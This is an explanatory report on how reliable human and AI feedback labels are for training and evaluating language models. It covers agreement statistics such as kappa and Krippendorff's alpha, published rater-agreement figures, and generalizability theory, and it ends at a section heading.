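# Which kinds of feedback labels are reliable enough to train and evaluate AI systems

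## Feedback labels and how agreement on them is measured

Companies that build AI language models collect judgments of what those models write. A rater, either a person or another AI model (an AI rater), reads a model's answer, called a response, and records whether it is better than an alternative, how good it is on a scale, or whether it meets a stated requirement. This record is called a label. Developers train models on labels so that the models write more of what raters approve of, and they also use labels to compare finished models.

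Raters often disagree. Two people may give the same response opposite labels, and one person may change their label a few days later. How much disagreement a developer can tolerate depends on the kind of label, how it is used, and what causes the disagreement.

### Kinds of label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do with a phone that has fallen into water, and it answers, "Switch it off, dry it with a towel and leave it in a bag of rice overnight." Switching the phone off is sound advice, but the rice is a folk remedy, and the chatbot doesn't warn against charging a wet phone.

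A rater giving a **pairwise preference** sees this response next to another one, which recommends standing the phone in front of a fan, and picks the one with the fan. Developers usually train on preferences. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some collection forms offer five steps from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and others offer eight steps and no tie, but developers commonly reduce the result to a winner and a loser before they train on it. The winner may still be a bad response, because the rater only compares it with the alternative shown. Preferences are also used for evaluation. Visitors to the public site Arena choose between two models' responses, and *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, among the tests that use comparisons.

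To give an **overall score**, the rater looks at one response alone and rates it, say, 3 out of 5. A thumbs up or down is the crudest version. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* reports that almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Developers can also turn scores into pairs by matching the top-scored response to a prompt with a lower-scored one, as was done with the UltraFeedback dataset. Scores are common in evaluation. For example, raters for the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench grade responses from 1 to 10.

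Preferences and overall scores are holistic judgments, meaning that one label covers every aspect of a response. A rater who preferred one response to another may have cared about accuracy, length or tone, and the label doesn't record which.

A **criterion verdict** is a narrower label. It records a rater's decision on whether a response meets one criterion in a rubric, which is a written set of criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn these verdicts into a training signal by weighting each criterion and adding the weighted verdicts into a single number. Suppose "tells the user to switch the phone off" is worth three points, "warns against charging it wet" two and "does not recommend rice" one. The phone response then earns three points out of six, and anyone can see which criteria it failed.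 Benchmarks also use verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 physician verdicts on medical answers.

Finally, a rater can make a **comparison with a reference answer**, a model solution supplied with the response. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) contains a typical instruction to rate the response from 1 to 5 for completeness and factual accuracy, where accuracy includes not contradicting the reference. If the reference advises against rice, the phone response might drop to a 2. The same paper has a version for choosing between two responses, so developers can add a reference answer to other kinds of label. Reference answers have a long history in testing. Yang's group notes that several early legal benchmarks scored models by whether they recovered a predefined answer.

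Raters cannot judge every response a model writes while it is learning, so developers usually use the labels they have to train a **reward model**. This is a neural network, often an existing language model with a small extra layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good raters would find the response. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training it on either scores or pairs. For pairs, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula linking comparisons to scores. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives. The language model is trained on an estimate of the raters' judgments, and that estimate is fitted to their labels, including the errors.

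### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in labels that reflects real differences between the things judged. Validity is whether the labels measure what the developer wants to measure. Labels can be reliable without being valid. For example, if ten raters all believe that rice dries phones, they will consistently prefer an answer that recommends rice to one that recommends a fan. Their labels will be very reliable, but they won't show which advice saves phones.

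Labels can be reliable without being valid, but they cannot be valid if they change at random from one rater to the next. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates this with thermometers. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but inaccurate, while one whose readings jump around is useless. It therefore makes sense to check reliability first, and the cheapest way is to give two raters the same responses and see how often they agree.

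### From percent agreement to kappa

Percent agreement is the percentage of responses that two raters label the same way, out of those they both labelled. It is simple to compute but easy to misread, because raters agree on some responses by chance. Two raters choosing at random between two equally likely labels would agree about half the time.

Jacob Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

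kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two raters would agree if each kept their own proportions of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The counts below, for 100 items, come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014). Here they stand for two raters passing or failing responses.

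| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| **A fails** | 6 | 45 | 51 |
| **Total** | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The raters agree on 40 + 45 = 85 responses, so observed agreement is 0.85. Rater A passes 49% of responses and rater B passes 46%, so by chance both would pass a response with probability 0.49 × 0.46 = 0.225, and both would fail it with probability 0.51 × 0.54 = 0.275. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which means the raters achieved 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

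### When almost everything passes

In that table, passes and fails are about equally common. Labels of AI responses are often much less balanced, because a competent model meets most simple requirements most of the time. This imbalance strongly affects kappa, as the table below shows. In each row, two raters agree on 90 out of 100 responses.

| Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Chance agreement | Kappa |
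|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

The evenly split row is for comparison, and the other three are cases from Shankar and Bangdiwala. In the bottom row, each rater passes 95% of the responses. Two raters who each passed 95% at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The actual raters agree slightly less often, 90% of the time, so kappa is just below zero.

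Real raters can also have high percent agreement but low kappa when one label is much more common than the other. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) compared two veterinary eye specialists' decisions on whether to clear 60 dogs for breeding, based on the dogs' left eyes. The specialists agreed on 53 of the 60, or 88%, yet kappa was only 0.18 because they cleared nearly every dog. When Kowalska's team altered the data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between yes and no, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compares three AI raters and also attributes a combination of high percent agreement and low kappa to imbalanced labels.

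Statisticians have argued since the 1980s about whether this is a defect. Shankar and Bangdiwala call it a paradox and recommend a different coefficient, the B-statistic, which is 0.895 for the bottom row, almost the same as percent agreement. That seems too generous for feedback labels. Ten responses in that row got a fail from one rater and a pass from the other, and none got a fail from both, so a developer looking for bad responses would have none that both raters identified.

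Two good raters can get a kappa near zero when a batch contains almost nothing bad, and the same two could get a high kappa on a more mixed batch. Because kappa depends on both the raters and the batch, comparing kappas from batches with different pass rates is risky. Fixed cut-offs (0.60 is common, and some texts ask for 0.80) also mean little unless the pass rate is reported with them.

Reporting agreement on passes and on fails separately, as Kowalska and colleagues suggest, is a simple precaution. Agreement on passes is twice the number of joint passes, divided by the sum of twice the joint passes and all the disagreements. Agreement on fails is calculated the same way from joint fails. The figures are 94% and 22% for the dogs, and 95% and 0% for the bottom row of the table. Small batches need extra care because they contain only a few cases of the rare label. Moving just five responses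 from "both pass" to "both fail" can raise kappa from −0.05 to 0.44.

### Scales and larger groups of raters

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is wasteful for scores. A 4 against a 5 is a near miss and a 1 against a 5 is a flat contradiction. Quadratic weighted kappa charges each disagreement the square of its distance, so a one-step gap costs 1 and a four-step gap costs 16. It then compares the average cost with the average cost expected by chance:

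weighted kappa = 1 − (observed cost / chance cost)

Suppose rater A scores five responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, rater B scores them 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, and rater C scores them 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. B and C each match A on three of the five responses, so plain kappa is 0.50 for both. Weighted kappa is 0.86 for B, whose scores have an average squared difference from A's of 0.4, against 2.8 expected by chance. It is −0.60 for C, who gives the highest score to the response A scored lowest and the lowest score to the one A scored highest. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses weighted kappa to compare experts with one another, and then to compare crowd workers and an AI rater with the experts' median score.

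Cohen's kappa, weighted or not, measures agreement between two raters who have both labelled every item. In most labelling projects, though, dozens of people each label a different subset of the data. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with either categories or numerical scales. Its formula has the same form as kappa's, 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), but the expected disagreement is what one would find between labels drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of who gave them. Because alpha allows any number of raters, it can also be used to test an AI rater. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes adding the AI to a group of human raters and computing alpha for the mixed group, to check whether the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

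Alpha can also be low despite high raw agreement when labels are skewed. For the 90-5-5-0 table, it too is −0.05. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), four text-labelling studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive had raw agreement above 85% and an alpha below 0.45.

### What one agreement figure leaves out

All these coefficients measure how much raters disagree, but not why. Disagreement can come from unclear content, loose instructions or differences between labellers, and a single coefficient doesn't separate these sources. Borgohain and Mariathas take this three-way division from earlier work on annotation.

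The same percent agreement can result from different problems that need different fixes. Suppose two raters judge 100 responses against the criterion "gives an adequate safety warning" and agree on 80. Rater B may be stricter and fail 20 responses that A passes. The developer can then correct for B's strictness, or at least avoid comparing a response that B judged with one that A judged. Or the word "adequate" may be unclear, in which case the developer needs to rewrite the criterion. Or the wording may be fine and 20 of the responses borderline, in which case more raters per response would help but a new rubric would not.

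Kappa can even be misleadingly higher for raters who differ more in strictness. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare tables in which two raters agree on 60 cases out of 100. When one rater passes 60% of cases and the other 70%, kappa is 0.13. When one passes 60% and the other only 30%, kappa is 0.26. The second pair scores higher because raters with such different pass rates would agree less often by chance, so less is subtracted from their observed agreement.

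The full table helps somewhat. If nearly all the disagreements are in the cell where A passes a response and B fails it, B is the harsher of the two on this criterion. But the table doesn't show whether B is harsh about everything or only reads the word "adequate" more strictly than A does. To find out, a developer needs B's labels on other criteria, other raters' labels on this one, and a way of dividing the total variation among raters, criteria and responses.

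## How far raters agree on overall preferences and scores

When two people choose the better of two AI responses, they usually pick the same one between 55% and 80% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, or less if they can also call a tie. The range has hardly changed since 2020, although many projects now hire experts instead of crowdworkers and the responses have grown from short summaries to long reports.

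### Early figures

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to pick the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. These labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one subset of the comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference was within the margin of error. The researchers had defined the task themselves, so their disagreement on about a quarter of the pairs is unlikely to come from misreading the instructions.

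Most comparisons had only one rater, so the team drew 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. Where enough labelers had judged the same pair, the majority vote of three matched the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeler. Discussion helped far more, with researchers agreeing on about 95% of comparisons when they talked them over, presumably partly because they pointed out errors that one of them had missed. But their judgments were then no longer independent, so the 95% doesn't show how often raters would agree without discussion.

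OpenAI found similar rates of agreement on a much wider range of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on its InstructGPT models, reports a rate of 72.6% for the contractors who labelled the training data and 77.3% for a second group. The first group's rate was slightly lower even though only that group had taken a screening test, which checked, among other things, how well their labels matched the researchers' own.

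Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported lower agreement. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time on about 320 of these comparisons, even though the dataset left out the crowdworkers' weakest preferences. The company had vetted the workers on how well they wrote, let them decide what "helpful" meant, and did not expect them to check many facts. It suspected that the 320 comparisons were an unlucky sample, because its reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

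### Figures since late 2024

More recent projects often use experts and give them more time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared finished work from their own occupations, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and took over an hour per comparison on average. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five paid experts, four of them with doctorates, ranked long AI-written reports on computer science questions, taking 45 to 50 minutes to rank three. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) also covers research reports and used a pool of 16 experts. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), caregivers and specialists compared conversations about dementia care. *TaP* (2025) and *HREF* (2024) cover more ordinary chatbot responses.

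| Source | Items with several raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | 300 pairs | nearly 80% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 5,651 pairs, three experts each | 71.4% (Fleiss' kappa 0.43) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 220 tasks, three graders for each AI work product | 71% |
| *HREF* | four raters per pair | 67.0% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 600 pairs, two experts each | 55.0% |
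| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 400 pairs, three raters each | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters. The 600 pairs in Hwang's study come from 200 rankings of three reports each, so they carry less information than 600 separate judgments would.

Agreement also varies by subject within a dataset. In the 5,651 pairs of research reports, all three experts chose the same report 57.8% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. Experts seem to agree more when the subject matter is checkable, though they still disagreed about many legal reports.

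Expert raters agree with each other no more than raters did in 2020. This may be because the comparisons got harder as the raters got better, or because experts want different things. Hwang and colleagues also had their experts judge the relevance, completeness and citations of some reports separately. One expert's overall preferences followed relevance and completeness most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. More training would not necessarily make these two experts agree more often.

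Some published figures are much higher than those in the table, but they were calculated after filtering out disagreement. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 pairs. Three to five people labelled each pair on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Nvidia then kept the three labels closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), which describes an earlier Nvidia dataset, reports a kappa of 0.49 for the raw labels and 0.84 after the same kind of filtering. Keeping only the closest labels would produce a kappa above zero even if the raters had guessed, so the filtered figure describes the cleaned dataset and is a poor measure of how often people agree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which does not filter labels this way, reports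 weighted kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, and 0.39 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2 scores.

Raters also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They did so in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called that response "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". These samples are small (17 of 29 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 75%), but if the rates are roughly right, a good part of the disagreement between two raters would also appear if one person rated the same comparisons twice.

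### Close pairs

How often raters agree depends heavily on how much better one response is than the other. Suppose a fraction p of all raters would choose response A. Two random raters both choose A with probability p², and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If 90% of raters prefer A, two raters chosen at random will agree 82% of the time. If 70% prefer A, they will agree only 58% of the time, which looks poor even though A is a clear favourite. If raters are evenly split, agreement will be 50%, however careful they are.

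Votes on real pairs range from even splits to unanimity. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the Reddit summaries. One post asked whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip or see new ones. Both summaries conveyed this, and the votes split 11 to 11. The other post was about dating a married man. One summary contained a confusing sentence about what friends see, and all 22 votes went to the other summary.

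Stiennon and colleagues saw the same effect in their own judgments. They agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when they compared a weaker model's summary with one that a person had written. In Hwang's study, the experts agreed on 55.3% of comparisons between the two best systems, one of which was a variant of the other, and on 73.1% of comparisons between the best system and the worst. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often. This could be because the responses were close in quality, but it could also be because those raters were more hesitant in general.

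Agreement rates from different datasets are hard to compare because they depend on how many of the pairs are close. Suppose raters agree on 90% of clear pairs and 50% of close ones. The same raters will agree 80% of the time overall if three quarters of the pairs are clear, 70% if half are, and 60% if a quarter are. Kappa doesn't fix this, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for how close the pairs are. If the two labels are equally common, the kappas are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

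Hwang and colleagues report that their experts agreed 55% of the time, compared with about 68% on two other benchmarks for research reports and 84% on a third. Their study compared six systems, several of them similar in quality, while the other benchmarks compared three or four, so the lower agreement doesn't mean their experts were worse. A developer who samples both responses from one model should also expect low agreement. Before blaming the raters, the developer would need to know how often they agree on pairs where one response is clearly better.

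### Ties and forced choices

If raters can call a tie, someone has to decide what happens when one rater picks a winner and the other doesn't. The choice can move the agreement rate by more than 20 points. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, with two students on each pair. They could choose either response or neither. The two students gave identical labels 59% of the time and picked opposite winners 19% of the time. In the remaining 22%, only one of them had a preference. These labels yield four different agreement rates:

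| Treatment of a tie against a winner | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Count it as disagreement | 59% |
| Count it as half an agreement | 70% |
| Leave it out | 76% |
| Count it as agreement | 81% |

Hwang's 55% is a strict figure, which counts a tie against a winner as a disagreement. The team says that giving half credit for those comparisons would raise it to 82.9%, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, so they probably either gave full credit or left those comparisons out. In either case, the experts picked opposite winners in fewer than one comparison in five. Stiennon and colleagues excluded every comparison in which either person was indifferent, so their 77% and 73% are higher than a strict count would give.

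A tie option also lowers the agreement that raters would reach by chance. The students chose the first response 43% of the time, the second 37% and neither 20%, so chance agreement was about 36%, not 50%. Their strict agreement of 59% therefore corresponds to an unweighted kappa of about 0.36, while the 71.4% agreement on the 5,651 pairs of research reports corresponds to 0.43. Most of the 12-point gap between the two percentages comes from the number of options.

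Raters differ in how often they call ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, some experts never called a tie, while one called ties in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who called more ties also agreed less with the group's consensus.

Nvidia removed the tie option from HelpSteer2-Preference to stop raters from avoiding a choice. This revealed some real differences, as 45.5% of pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score still showed an overall preference. But forcing a choice cannot create a difference where raters see none. In 22% of the samples, the labels pointed in different directions and averaged about zero. Wang and colleagues dropped those samples before training, which raised kappa again, from 0.84 to 0.88. Close pairs can therefore appear as ties, disagreements or missing data, depending on the rating form and how the data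 are filtered.

### Are pairs more reliable than single scores?

Many developers collect preferences because they believe people compare more reliably than they score. There is good reason to expect this, since raters use scales differently, and a harsh rater who marks down both responses can still prefer the same one as a lenient rater. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* had average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. One gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. When they compared pairs instead, their rankings had correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Part of that advantage may come from the extra judgments, since building a ranking from pairs usually means looking at each item several times.

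In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), crowdworkers also agreed more often when choosing between two messages (57.3% of the time) than when scoring one message from 1 to 5 (44.2%). Part of this gap reflects the number of options, which was three for the comparison and five for the scale. If people had used all the options equally often, chance agreement would have been 33% and 20%, and agreement corrected for chance would be 0.36 and 0.30. The 0.30 still understates agreement on the scores, because it gives no credit for near misses such as a 4 and a 5.

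Dsouza and Kovatchev ran a more direct test. The same students who compared the 720 pairs also scored all 1,440 responses individually, at a different time and in a different order. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the preferences with their strength. The researchers then turned each student's scores into preferences, by treating the higher-scored response as the winner, and got nearly the same agreement as from direct comparison:

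| | Direct comparison | Preference derived from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Identical labels | 59% | 54% |
| Opposite winners | 19% | 14% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Direct comparison produced more exact matches than scoring but also more outright contradictions, because with scoring, one student often gave both items the same score. The students had deliberately vague instructions about what "quality" meant, and trained raters with a detailed guide might produce a different result. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that pairwise comparisons are always more reliable.

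The HelpSteer2 data also suggest that comparing responses is not much easier than scoring them. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports an initial weighted kappa of 0.47 for helpfulness scores, close to the 0.49 for raw preferences. The two figures may come from different stages of the project, since agreement on scores rose to 0.71 after the team clarified its guidelines and removed raters who often disagreed with the others. The figures are also not independent, because raters scored both responses just before comparing them.

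The two formats may not measure the same thing. When Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's direct preferences with those derived from the student's scores, only 60% were identical, and 12% were reversed. The pairs of responses on which two students strongly disagreed in one format were mostly different from those on which they disagreed in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task's format than on the responses. This conclusion may be premature, because the students never repeated a task in the same format. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did repeat tasks in the same format, and they kept to their first choice only 68% of the time. Some of the apparent effect of format could therefore be people changing their minds from one day to the next.

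## Generalizability theory: splitting rating variance into its sources

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for working out where variation in scores comes from. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues described it fully in a 1972 book, and it is now a standard tool in educational testing, where examiners disagree about essays much as raters disagree about AI responses. Its predecessor, classical test theory, treats each score as a true value plus a single error term. Generalizability theory separates the error by source, which helps a developer decide whether to recruit more raters, write more prompts or ask the same raters twice.

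### The facets of a judgment

The analysis starts with a list of facets, which are the conditions of a judgment that could have been different. Suppose rater B gives the wet-phone response a 3 out of 5.

| Facet | What could have been different |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The user could have asked about a wet laptop |
| Response | The chatbot could have answered the same question differently |
| Criterion | B could have scored safety instead of overall quality |
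| Rater | Someone else could have scored the response |
| Occasion | B could have scored it a week later |
| Instructions | The guidelines could have told B to look up every claim |
| Reference answer | B could have seen a model answer that advised against rice |

If the developer wants to know how good each response is, the response is the object of measurement. Differences between responses count as signal, and differences that come from the rater or the occasion count as error. The developer is trying to estimate each response's universe score, the average rating it would get across all the raters and occasions the developer would accept.

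The sources of variance a developer can estimate depend on which raters score which responses. In a crossed design, every rater scores every response, while in a nested design, each response has its own raters. A response in a nested design that happens to get strict raters will look worse than it is. The lecture notes *Generalizability Theory* explain that a nested design also makes it impossible to separate a rater's general strictness from that rater's reaction to the particular response.

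Facets can also be random or fixed. Raters are a random facet if they stand in for a larger group, such as all the doctors a company might have hired. A rubric is usually fixed, because the developer uses the same one throughout and doesn't intend the results to apply to other rubrics. With AI raters, either choice can make sense. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the AI rater as fixed because researchers usually pick a particular model on purpose. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) treats AI raters as a sample from the models someone might plausibly have used.

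### From scores to variance components

The simplest case is a crossed design in which several raters each score every response once:

score = overall average + response effect + rater effect + remainder

Suppose all scores average 3.0, the phone response averages 2.6, and B's scores average 2.7. The response effect is −0.4 and the rater effect is −0.3, so B's expected score for the phone response is 2.3. B gave it a 3, which leaves a remainder of +0.7, perhaps because B liked its mention of rice.

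Each of the three effects has its own variance across the whole set of scores. These are the variance components, and they add up to the total variance of a single score. One common way to estimate them uses three quantities called mean squares. For 100 responses and five raters, these are:

- responses: 5 × the variance of the 100 response averages
- raters: 100 × the variance of the five rater averages
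- remainder: the sum of the squared remainders, divided by 99 × 4

Suppose they come to 2.5, 10.5 and 0.5. The components are then:

response = (2.5 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.40

rater = (10.5 − 0.5) / 100 = 0.10

remainder = 0.50

The subtraction is needed because averages of noisy scores differ even when the responses are equally good. The response averages have a variance of 2.5 / 5 = 0.50. Each averages five scores, so the remainder alone would produce a variance of 0.50 / 5 = 0.10. Only the other 0.40 reflects differences between responses.

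Statisticians call this estimation step a generalizability study, or G study. Borgohain and Mariathas ran a similar analysis on the physician verdicts in HealthBench.

### Ranking responses and meeting a standard

The next step, called a D study (D for decision), uses the components to predict how reliable other designs would be. There are two reliability coefficients, one for ranking and one for comparing scores with a fixed standard. With n raters:

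relative reliability = response / (response + remainder / n)

absolute reliability = response / (response + (rater + remainder) / n)

Textbooks call the relative coefficient the generalizability coefficient and the absolute one the dependability coefficient. The relative coefficient leaves out the rater component because a strict rater who scores every response lowers all the scores equally, which doesn't change their order. But if the developer discards every response that scores below 3, strictness can change which responses the developer keeps, so the absolute coefficient includes the rater component.

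| Raters per response | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Going from one rater to two adds 0.18 to relative reliability, while going from five to ten adds only 0.09. The relative column applies when the same raters score every response. If each response has its own raters, which is more realistic for many labelling projects, differences in their strictness also affect the ranking, so the absolute column applies even to rankings.

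Both coefficients fall when the responses are similar in quality. Suppose one well-trained model wrote all 100 responses, so the response component is 0.10 instead of 0.40. Relative reliability with one rater drops from 0.44 to 0.17, although the raters are as careful as before. Raters also agree less often on pairs that are close in quality, for the same reason.

The standard error of measurement avoids this problem. It is the square root of the error variance, in the same units as the scores. In this example, the absolute standard error is √0.60 = 0.77 points with one rater and 0.35 points with five, regardless of how much the responses differ. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, says that it often makes sense to report both a coefficient and an error variance, and that it always makes sense to report the variance components.

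### More raters or more tasks?

Most evaluations involve at least two facets, because a system answers many prompts and one or more raters score the answers. Brennan works through an example from school science. In 1989–90, California students rotated through five stations, where they did tasks such as identifying rocks and finding out why the fish in a lake were dying. The student was the object of measurement, and three raters scored each student's written answers to every task from 0 to 4.

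| Component | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.298 | 29% |
| Task | 0.092 | 9% |
| Rater | 0.003 | under 1% |
| Student by task | 0.493 | 48% |
| Student by rater | 0.000 | 0% |
| Task by rater | 0.002 | under 1% |
| Remainder | 0.148 | 14% |

The largest component is the interaction between student and task, which means that students who did well at one station often did poorly at another. The raters, by contrast, ranked the students almost identically. With two facets, the relative coefficient is the student component divided by itself plus three error terms:

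relative error = student by task / tasks + student by rater / raters + remainder / (tasks × raters)

More raters reduce only the second and third terms, which were already small. More tasks reduce the first.

| Design | Ratings per student | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 1 rater | 5 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 5 tasks, 3 raters | 15 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10 tasks, 1 rater | 10 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

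Ten tasks with one rater give a better ranking than five tasks with three raters, with two thirds as many ratings. Even with an unlimited number of raters, the five-task test would only reach a reliability of 0.75.

High agreement between raters can hide this problem. By Brennan's formula, two raters scoring the same single task would correlate at about 0.84, which most people would call good. But one rater's score on that task has a reliability of only 0.32 as a measure of general skill in science. The correlation is higher because it counts a student's luck with that task as signal. Treating the five tasks as a fixed facet similarly raises the coefficient for five tasks and three raters from 0.73 to 0.98, using the same scores. The 0.98 is correct if only those five tasks matter. In an AI evaluation, systems take the place of students and prompts take the place of tasks, and developers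 nearly always care about prompts that aren't in the benchmark.

Raters mattered so little in California presumably because they had good training and a clear rubric. Brennan warns against assuming that raters matter this little everywhere. Studies from 1912 and 1913 found that teachers gave widely different grades to the same high school work.

AI raters can differ a lot too. Messing studied three that judged whether 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, were safe. The study estimated the average score over the whole set, which a lenient AI rater would shift. Differences in the AI raters' overall leniency contributed 43.8% of the variance of that average, and differences in how they judged particular responses contributed another 16.7%. Messing used a D study to compare 360 designs by cost. Using three AI raters and three wordings of their instructions, instead of one of each,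 would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every judgment eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

### Ranking systems and judging single responses

The same labels can be reliable enough for evaluation and far too noisy for judging one response. Suppose several AI systems answer the same prompts and a different rater scores each answer. Leave aside differences in difficulty between prompts, which affect every system equally, and let the remaining variance divide as follows:

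| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| System | 0.05 |
| System by prompt | 0.35 |
| Remainder | 0.60 |

In most evaluations, the object of measurement is the system. A single label has a reliability of only 0.05 as a measure of the system, but an evaluation averages over many prompts. With 500 prompts, the other two variance components shrink to a total of (0.35 + 0.60) / 500 = 0.0019, so the ranking of systems has a reliability of 0.05 / 0.0519, or about 0.96.

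In training, the object of measurement is usually the single response. The signal therefore includes how well the system did on this particular prompt, which brings it to 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40, and one label has a reliability of 0.40. Labels on the other 499 prompts don't raise that figure. The developer would need six raters for this response to reach 0.80, and about 39 to match the 0.96 of the system ranking. A reward model can average out some of the noise by learning from many similar responses, so training responses may not all need six raters. But a stable leaderboard isn't evidence that the individual labels behind it are accurate.

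The 0.96 also depends on each label coming from a different rater. Many benchmarks use a single AI rater, which may rate some systems higher than other raters would, for instance because of their style. Adding prompts does not reduce this system-by-rater interaction, because the same rater judges all of them. If 0.02 of the 0.60 in the example comes from this interaction, reliability with 500 prompts falls from 0.96 to 0.70, and no number of prompts can raise it above 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.71.

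Anand measured this ceiling with about 350,000 scores from nine AI raters. On questions from MT-Bench and from AlpacaEval 2, another chatbot benchmark, differences between systems made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance, close to the 5% in the example. For MT-Bench, the ceiling with a single AI rater was 0.60. The nine raters included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the ceiling was 0.80. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on which AI raters one considers, and Anand argues that a reliability figure means little unless those raters are specified.

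When four AI raters instead chose between each system's response and one from a fixed baseline model, the ceiling rose to 0.986. This supports pairwise comparison much more strongly than the human studies do, but it concerns the ranking of systems over many prompts, not the reliability of single labels. The result comes from only 11 systems, some of them old and weak, though the ceiling stayed above 0.95 when Anand dropped the 2023 models. The comparisons also introduced response order as a new facet to control, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the AI rater saw its response first.

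### Repeated labels and three kinds of noise

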